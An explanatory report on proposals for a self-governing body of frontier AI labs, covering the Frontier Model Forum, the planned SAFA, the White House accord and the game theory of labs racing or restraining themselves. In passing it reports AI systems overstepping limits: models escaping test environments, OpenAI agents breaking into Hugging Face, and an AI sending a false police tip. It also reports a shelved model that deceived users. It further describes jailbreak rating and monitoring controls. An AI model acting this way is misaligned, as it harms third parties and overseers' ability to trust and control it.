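# A self-governing body of frontier AI labs with limited powers: how it could work, its precedents and its weaknesses

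## What a self-governing body of AI labs is, and how far one exists

A self-governing body of AI labs ("the body", for short) is an organisation that the companies building the most capable AI models would set up and run themselves, to write safety rules for their own work and hold one another to them. These companies are called frontier labs; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. As of early December 2026, they had a non-profit association for sharing safety practices, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and a voluntary accord with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but no organisation that could penalise a member for breaking a rule. According to press reports, three of the labs were planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

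The idea moved from essays to negotiations in 2026, after AI models began reaching computer systems that nobody had meant them to reach. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A federal law was unlikely to follow soon, which left much of the rule-making to the firms. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball called the September accord a stopgap and reported that Congress was at an impasse and President Trump opposed legislation.

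### Forms of self-regulation

Self-regulation means that an organisation of an industry's own firms writes rules for the industry and sometimes enforces them. Such arrangements vary greatly in strength, depending on who writes the rules and what happens to a firm that breaks one.

| Form | Who writes the rules | What a firm faces if it breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| A single firm's promise | The firm | Bad publicity, which it can soften by rewriting the promise |
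| A shared code | Several firms together, sometimes with a government or charity | Bad publicity and complaints from the other signatories |
| A body with penalties | An organisation of the firms | A published finding, a fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulation | An organisation of the firms, subject to a government agency's approval | The same penalties, and no way to resign and stay in business |
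| Direct regulation | A legislature or government agency | Legal orders, fines and court cases |

Frontier AI has many examples of the weaker forms of self-governance. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). That is one firm's promise, and OpenAI alone decides what counts as keeping it. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a shared code of ten principles for "responsible development". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text after King Charles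 III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

Examples of the stronger forms come from other industries. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The American example that AI executives cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for brokerage firms. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. FINRA is therefore supervised self-regulation, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which is direct regulation.

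Moving from a shared code to a body with penalties is a bigger step than the table suggests. Signatories to a code only have to agree on a text once, while members of a body have to fund its staff, settle on a procedure for deciding who broke a rule, and agree in advance to accept decisions they may dislike. Supervised self-regulation goes further, because firms can't leave and keep operating. Expulsion from a voluntary body matters to a firm only as much as the firm values membership, but a broker that FINRA expels loses its business.

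### A body with limited powers

A modest version of the body would publish its principles, so that anyone could compare them with what the labs do. Members would report openly on how they follow those principles and on what has gone wrong. The body's penalties would be small. It could publicly name, suspend or expel a member that fell short, but it could not stop a lab from training or releasing a model. It also would not see proprietary information, meaning what a lab keeps secret for commercial or security reasons: its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it), training data and methods, unreleased models and internal test results.

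Labs have reasons to accept this much. Published principles would add little to the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. If every member reports on the same points, a candid lab no longer looks worse than a rival that discloses less. Before it listed its shares, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, as Duball noted, and a company facing such claims could find it useful to show a court that it followed an agreed industry standard. An industry body that appears to work also weakens the case for regulating labs by law.

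They also have reasons to stop there. The body's members compete with one another, and anything its staff saw could reach a competitor through a leak or a committee that includes the competitor's employees. Some test results are dangerous to share with anyone, because a record of which safeguards fail could help attackers. Few companies would give rivals a vote on whether they may release a product. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This seems the weakest of the reasons, since under the accord he had just signed, each company is to bring in an outside auditor.

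A body that cannot inspect its members' internal information depends on what they tell it, and would have difficulty telling a lab that hid a failed safety test from one that had passed. Supporters of such a body and critics who see it as a distraction from law disagree mainly about whether open reports and small penalties can make up for this.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The oldest existing arrangement is the FMF, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so the threshold rises with every major release.

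Campus Technology (2023) listed the conditions for joining the Frontier Model Forum. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to their safety, and be willing to take part in joint initiatives and share research and information. An outsider could readily check only the first condition, since the others concern a company's attitude. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's dated news list.

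The Frontier Model Forum gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance science and independent research, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It can help its members agree on good practice, but it has no mandate to judge whether a member follows it or to act if one does not.

It has been fairly active within those limits. Its AI Safety Fund began making research grants in April 2024. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement, which it called the first of its kind, and in February 2026 it published an update on how members were exchanging information about threats and vulnerabilities. It has also issued technical reports, including one on how labs test whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

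The FMF's most recent product, a method for rating jailbreaks in the field of hacking, gives a good idea of what it can do. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Some jailbreaks are of little practical use and others would give an attacker real help, but companies have had no common way to tell how serious one is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the first version of the method, released in late 2026. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place it in a tier. The FMF intends to test whether different assessors give similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December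 2026.

Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the method, and several said their staff had helped with it. Competitors can evidently develop a technical measure together, even on a sensitive subject, without revealing their secrets. But the FMF offers the method as an aid to developers, researchers and policymakers. It has not required members to rate the jailbreaks they find, publish the ratings or fix the worst ones by a given date. A body with even limited powers would have to add such requirements.

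### The plan for a standards authority

The current public push for a stronger body began on 14 July 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, instead of a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). By 17 July, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also published plans. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but differed over the federal government's role in it, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

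What happened next inside the government is known mainly from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news outlet The Information. They said the White House considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order, which then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of that reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement among themselves before the government did anything more.

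During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code. Duball says this hack set off the year's safety push.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the discussions, who said that the three labs began talking before Amodei publicly called, in early September, for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also confirmed the collaboration.

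Most public information about SAFA comes from a single report of 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and from anonymous sources. The sources gave the provisional name and said that the body would operate without government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies have announced that the talks exist, but these details do not come from their announcements and could change.

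In 李's summary of the planned work, SAFA would support third-party testing before a lab releases a model, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what labs must do in practice to honour the voluntary commitments they have already made. Finally, it would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation, which would largely determine which companies the rules reach.

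The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for the testing frontier models now require. Running its own tests on unreleased models would require SAFA to handle proprietary information and make it more intrusive than the modest version described above, whereas if it only certified auditors, each lab could share that information with just the auditor it hires.

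Discussions about leadership had gone further than those about powers. The working group's list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group had yet to contact some of the people on its list. Stan reported that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

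The comparison with FINRA is rather generous to SAFA, because FINRA's authority rests on compulsory membership and a federal agency above it, and the reported plan for SAFA has no government oversight. Without those supports, SAFA would be a voluntary body that could penalize members only if its founders gave it that power, and would otherwise be a shared code with a staff. One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution in response to public worry, without necessarily solving the problem people were worried about.

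### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document at the White House. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia.

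Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to build:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
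- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and which sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

These four layers resemble the way large companies already handle their accounts. The auditor reports its findings to the board of the company that hired it, and none of the layers includes a report to the public, to the other signatories or to a regulator. This suits a lab that wants to protect its secrets, but it gives very little information to anyone hoping to compare one lab with another.

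Under another clause, which comes closer to creating a collective body, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and no one announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of the technology, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for misleading consumers.

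Opinions of the accord depend on what people expect to come after it. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework in many ways a positive step and saw a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, disagreed. He said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between the labs would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the labs' decisions. The text of the accord supports Pascal on at least one point, since a company that ignored it would lose only reputation.

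Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's signatories, although both belong to the FMF and Microsoft helped found it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in all three arrangements, as founders of the FMF, signatories of the accord and planners of SAFA. Meta belongs to the FMF and signed the accord, but SAFA's planners did not expect to include it in the first round of evaluations.

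### The position in December 2026

VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, a column published by the news site Axios on 20 October, that the leading AI companies were creating "a national self-governing structure". In their account, Trump had endorsed a framework under which the companies would regulate themselves, and potentially each other, without formal government monitoring. "Structure" is a strong word for what existed that month. The column says that the companies were working on different versions, all voluntary, and much of it is about their separate plans for giving away wealth. The accord gave no company authority over another.

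The same column reports a sign that the government had not given up all control. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force on AI, responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional", although the president had approved an entirely voluntary system only a few weeks earlier.

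On 3 December the task force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, met the six signatories and agreed dates for the accord's main promises. (The government now lists xAI as SpaceX.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. According to the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, which is softer wording than for the other promises.

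The accord's dates make it easier to check whether each company has an auditor on 1 January, but they are less help in judging the quality of the work. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The controls are supposed to detect problems in certain "critical areas", which the parties have yet to define fully, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The minimum standards are also internal to each company. Unless the companies use their regular meetings to agree on a common text, all six could meet the January deadline with different rules, and outsiders could not tell whose were the strictest.

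Two organisations could supply that common text. The FMF already has a mandate to support the development of standards, but it could not make any company adopt them. SAFA would have a broader remit. It had shown no public sign of launching by early December, though its reported launch target extends into early 2027.

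## Why competing labs would bind themselves, and why they break ranks

A lab that joins a body with penalties accepts rules that will sometimes delay its products, and competitors can take its customers during the delay. Companies in other industries have accepted such rules mainly because they shared a reputation that one careless firm could ruin, they wanted to prevent stricter laws, and they were in a race that each would have slowed if the others had. All three reasons apply to frontier AI to some degree. The race needs the most attention because competitive pressure gives labs a reason to agree to slow down together, but also lets a lab profit by breaking the agreement.

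### A shared reputation

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), the management scholars Michael Barnett and Andrew King treated an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one firm can damage for the rest. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so after an accident they think worse of them all. Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of others. This effect shrank after the industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety codes, in the late 1980s.

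Share prices reflect only what investors believed, though. Investors may have expected fewer accidents or expected the programme to hold off new laws, and either belief would have limited a fall in share prices even if no plant became safer.

Amodei (2026) made a similar argument about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He warned against dismissing the break-in as one company's failure and said that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them, much as American nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

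This motive is probably weaker for AI labs than it was for chemical companies. Many people know ChatGPT and Claude by name, and a customer alarmed by one can switch to the other in minutes. An accident at one lab could therefore bring its rivals business. Lawmakers are more likely than customers to treat all the labs alike.

### Forestalling stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how firms can pre-empt a law by restraining themselves just enough that campaigning for it stops being worthwhile. Suppose a law would give the public 10 units of benefit, and campaigning for it would take money and effort equal to 4 units. If the firms voluntarily provide slightly more than 6 units, the law would add less than 4, so its supporters would not campaign.

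Firms and the public can both gain when firms restrain themselves to head off a law, since the public gets most of the law's benefit without paying for a campaign to pass it. The theory also predicts that firms will restrain themselves more when the threat of law is greater. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where increases in conservation group membership were associated with larger cuts in emissions.

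AI labs faced some threat of regulation in late 2026. A federal law still looked unlikely, but California, New York and the European Union already required frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reported that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

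The labs' lobbying only partly fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid law. OpenAI backed a House bill that would make labs embed outside evaluators in their development work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that only wanted to avoid law would not ask for one, but a lab might well want a law that it helped write or that bound its rivals as tightly as itself.

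The theory is also harder to apply to AI. The public benefits only if people can see how much the firms are restraining themselves. Regulators could count pounds of toxic chemicals, but much of what a lab does about safety is proprietary. A lab might win the political benefit with an impressive document alone.

### The race as a repeated game

Lab executives often cite the race between labs as a reason to act together. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among labs with government measures that change their incentives.

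Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Imagine two labs that decide, with each new generation of models, whether to race or to restrain themselves by spending extra weeks on testing and security. In each round a lab receives one of four payoffs:

- T if it races while the other lab restrains itself
- R if both restrain themselves
- P if both race
- S if it restrains itself while the other lab races

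The dilemma arises when T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. With T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, a lab whose rival holds back gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A lab does better by racing in both cases, so in a single round both labs race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

Repetition can change this, because a lab that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a lab places on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient lab has a high δ. Suppose that each lab restrains itself for as long as the other does, and races forever after the first breach. A lab that always keeps the pact then receives

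R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A lab that breaks it now receives T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pact pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, which is what the lab loses in each later round once the pact has broken down. With the numbers above, the threshold is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A lab with a δ of 0.8 would get 30 by keeping the pact and 18 by breaking it. With a δ of 0.4, it would get 10 by keeping the pact and about 11.3 by breaking it.

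Passing the threshold makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two patient labs will still race if each expects the other to. A body could help by defining what counts as restraint. It could also reduce the gain from cheating, since a penalty lowers T and quick detection shortens the time a cheating lab collects it.

### What makes restraint harder

The payoffs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show which changes matter.

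| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The prize for being first grows | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A non-member takes some of the members' business | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A non-member takes the lead | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A race between the members would end in disaster | 10 | 6 | −10 | 0.20 |

The prize in AI is very large. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market while preparing to list its shares. As T rises, the threshold approaches 1, where a lab would have to care about the distant future as much as the present.

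A pact is also harder to sustain when the race may soon end. The threshold stays the same, but δ falls, because it is a lab's patience multiplied by the chance of another round. With a patience of 0.9 and a 90 percent chance of another round, δ is 0.81, above the threshold of 0.5. If the chance drops to 50 percent, δ is 0.45 and the pact fails. If both labs know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

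Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slowed down. A lab that believes this, and also believes that whoever gets there first will stay ahead, expects to gain more by breaking the rules and expects rivals to have fewer chances left to punish it.

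A company outside the pact makes restraint less valuable to the pact's members, and they cannot discipline it by threatening to race because it is already racing. If the outsider would take the lead whatever the members do, the payoff from mutual restraint (R) may fall as low as the payoff from mutual racing (P), and then no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

The δ needed to sustain the pact may also differ between members. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader that would keep its lead under a pact might have an R of 8 and need a δ of only 0.25, while a lab stuck in third place with an R of 4 would need 0.75. The pact lasts only if every member's δ meets its own threshold.

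Restraint becomes easier to sustain, however, if the labs expect an unrestrained race to end in a disaster that would hurt them all, because this lowers P. Whether they can cooperate therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think their own models are.

### Acting alone in 2026

Three decisions by labs in 2026 give some evidence of how strong these pressures are. The first was Anthropic's decision in February to replace its guarantee that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its original policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from more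 ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Thomas, who wants Congress to create a body for AI on the model of FINRA, concluded that competition had left Anthropic no choice. Anthropic's own account is less stark. In the policy, the company acknowledges that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the safeguards it had planned for more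 capable models might be impossible without collective action. The episode shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise made only to itself, but it doesn't prove that rivals forced the change, because a lab that wanted more freedom could have given the same reasons.

The new policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will aim to follow its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This resembles the strategy in the repeated game, in which each lab restrains itself as long as the other does. To follow it, Anthropic needs trustworthy information about its rivals, which a self-governing body could help supply.

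OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence that labs will sometimes hold back despite competition. The company had planned to release the model in October, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

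So a lab can hold back a model without a pact. But OpenAI probably gave up little by doing so. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Users had also expected the shelved model to be better at working without human help, and an agent that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is poorly suited to that. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the model, so the decision doesn't show whether it would withhold one that pleased its customers but endangered others. OpenAI also set the standard itself, and it confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

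Anthropic's decision to delay training is a better test because no faulty product prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

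*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the forecasting model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. If the estimate is right, Anthropic also gave up less than six weeks of its lead.

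Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, which has a larger effect in the same model. Lifland estimated that keeping to this rule as AI research accelerates would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants for all frontier labs, would delay it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their work is not an independent check, since it relies on the same model, but both sets of results fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain from a slowdown.

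Outsiders also had trouble telling how real the training delay was. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Even if that is right, a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want better evidence.

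### Private reasons for care

The model so far assumes that racing alone is profitable, but labs have private reasons to doubt that. Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months, by Amodei's account in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). It remained a leading lab. Investors did not obviously punish the training delay either. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, although one morning's trading is thin evidence.

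Staff may matter even more than investors, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

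Liability gives labs another reason to be careful, since people they harm can sue. It works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A lab with $1 trillion in assets that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it weigh the whole loss in advance. For this reason, Thomas argues that labs will discount their liability for catastrophes. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, because he doesn't think lawsuits alone can ensure safety.

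In the repeated game, these private reasons lower T, the payoff from racing alone. If T is 7 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If T is less than 6, a lab gains nothing by breaking a pact that the others are keeping, so members need only reassurance that the others are keeping it. Labs may already be in that position over faults that customers notice, such as an agent that ignores instructions. They are less likely to be in it over a model that serves its customers well but could help a stranger build a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab.

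## Who belongs, who votes and who pays

Before a self-governing body writes any safety rules, its founders must decide which firms belong, how members vote and where the money comes from. If they leave out a strong competitor, the members have less reason to restrain themselves. If a few large labs control the votes or the budget, the rules may mainly limit their smaller rivals. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) covers these choices in detail, but it assumes that Congress would make membership compulsory and put a government agency, the supervisor, above the body. The founders of a voluntary body would face the same choices without that backing from Congress.

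### Which firms count as frontier labs

Thomas would include any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 met this threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Thomas's figure, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A capability test would instead be based on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

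The companies below are invented, but they show where the three approaches differ.

| Company | Thomas's threshold | Anthropic's threshold | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $10 billion in AI revenue | In | In | In |
| New lab: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $600 million a year on research | In | Out | Probably in |
| Large technology company: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion a year on AI research | Out | In | Depends on the model |
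| Small lab copying a stronger model: 10²⁴ operations, $50 million a year on research | Out | Out | In, if the copy is good enough |

The small lab could use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can take far less computation than building the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges that training a dangerous model may take less computation over time and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. Thomas also wants to eventually replace the computation threshold with a capability test.

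With a capability test, however, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether its maker belongs, and a lab that would rather stay outside has little reason to cooperate. A computation threshold is simpler, but labs often keep their training computation secret, so a body without access to proprietary information would have to rely on the labs' own figures. Outsiders can check revenue more easily, at least for companies that publish accounts.

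Thomas points out that whoever sets the membership threshold decides who bears the costs and who votes, so incumbents have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Thomas would therefore leave the threshold to the supervisor, which could also designate individual firms that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid it. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society. The reported plan for SAFA has no government supervisor, so the founders would presumably set the threshold themselves.

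Anthropic's own proposals don't fit the simplest version of this worry, that a large lab will try to impose costs on small ones. In July 2025, its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, and called for exempting smaller developers. By June 2026 the company had raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which would exempt more of its potential competitors.

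An exempt company also has no say, though. Thomas wants the criteria to include start-ups that develop new models, so that someone represents their interests. A start-up might reasonably prefer either arrangement, depending on how much it expects the rules to cost and how soon it expects to grow large enough for them to apply.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Any membership rule would struggle to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they can stay in use whatever their makers do. Thomas would have the companies that deploy these models follow the supervisor's rules but take no part in the body. The supervisor could keep a register of cleared models, tested at public expense, and a company using one would attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards through further training.

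Foreign labs would also have to follow the rules without votes or board seats. Foreign companies that list their shares on American stock exchanges already follow rules they did not help write. Thomas would deny foreign labs a vote mainly for security reasons, because their staff could not get clearance for sensitive biological and cyber testing. Thomas would also bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering access to a foreign model with secret weights until the body had certified the version sold in the United States.

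A voluntary body could do little of this, because it cannot tell a cloud company what to sell. But if it never handled secret test results, it would have less reason to keep foreign labs out, because a Chinese or European member would see the same public reports as everyone else. If those labs were willing to join, admitting them could also leave fewer outsiders racing while the members hold back.

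Foreign governments may not accept the standards of an American industry body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist treating such a body as an international authority (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). According to Thomas, Google has suggested a longer-term solution in which each country tests its own firms' models and recognises the other countries' approvals.

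### The objections of firms outside SAFA

SAFA's planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The planners had not settled the rules for membership. 李 reported that some people in the industry feared SAFA would become a barrier to entry and keep competitors, especially open-source developers, from helping to write the standards.

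Meta rejects the idea of reviewing models before release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google's plan for a standards body would have labs submit models up to thirty days before release, which is about the delay Zuckerberg warned against. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. A seat on SAFA's board would not resolve the disagreement over review before release, but it would let Meta argue its case before the rules were final.

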